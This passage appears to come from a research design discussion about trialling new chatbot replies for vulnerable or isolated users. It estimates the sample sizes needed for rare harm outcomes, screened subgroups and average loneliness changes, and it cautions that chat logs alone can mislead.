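| Contact with people | Days with a conversation in person, and whether anyone knows what they discuss with the chatbot | A count of acquaintances may hide the lack of a confidant |
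| Harm from the response | Shame, secrecy, lost comfort, or a move to another chatbot | The people it harmed may be the first to stop answering |

The researchers should not rely on chat logs alone to measure success. A user who learns that the word "mission" prompts a lecture from the chatbot will avoid the word, and the logs will look better even though the user has not improved.

The trial would need a large sample because the outcome is rare. If 0.15 percent of users are harmed under the current chatbot and the new replies halve that, the trial would need about 31,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The researchers would expect only about 47 harmed users in the group with the current chatbot and 23 in the group with the new replies. If a fifth of participants dropped out, they would have to recruit about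 39,000 per group. If the replies prevented only a quarter of cases, they would need about 146,000 per group, before allowing for dropout.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could find that many people but could hardly interview each one. It could send them all a short questionnaire, then interview those whose answers suggest harm and a random sample of the rest.

A trial could be much smaller if it included only users who had shown a warning sign. If 10.7 percent of them were harmed, as in the earlier example, and the new replies halved that share, about 400 people per group would be enough. With a weaker sign, where only 1.5 percent were harmed, the trial would need about 3,100 per group. Most participants would still be false alarms, so the trial would also show whether the replies annoyed or hurt people who had not been harmed. It would not show whether the replies help harmed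 users who never showed the sign.

Average changes are easier to detect. About 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect a change in loneliness of 0.1 standard deviations, the size Zhao and colleagues found. But the average could improve while a few isolated users got worse. The researchers should therefore decide in advance to examine people with no confidant separately, and to stop the trial if serious harm becomes more common among those who get the new replies.
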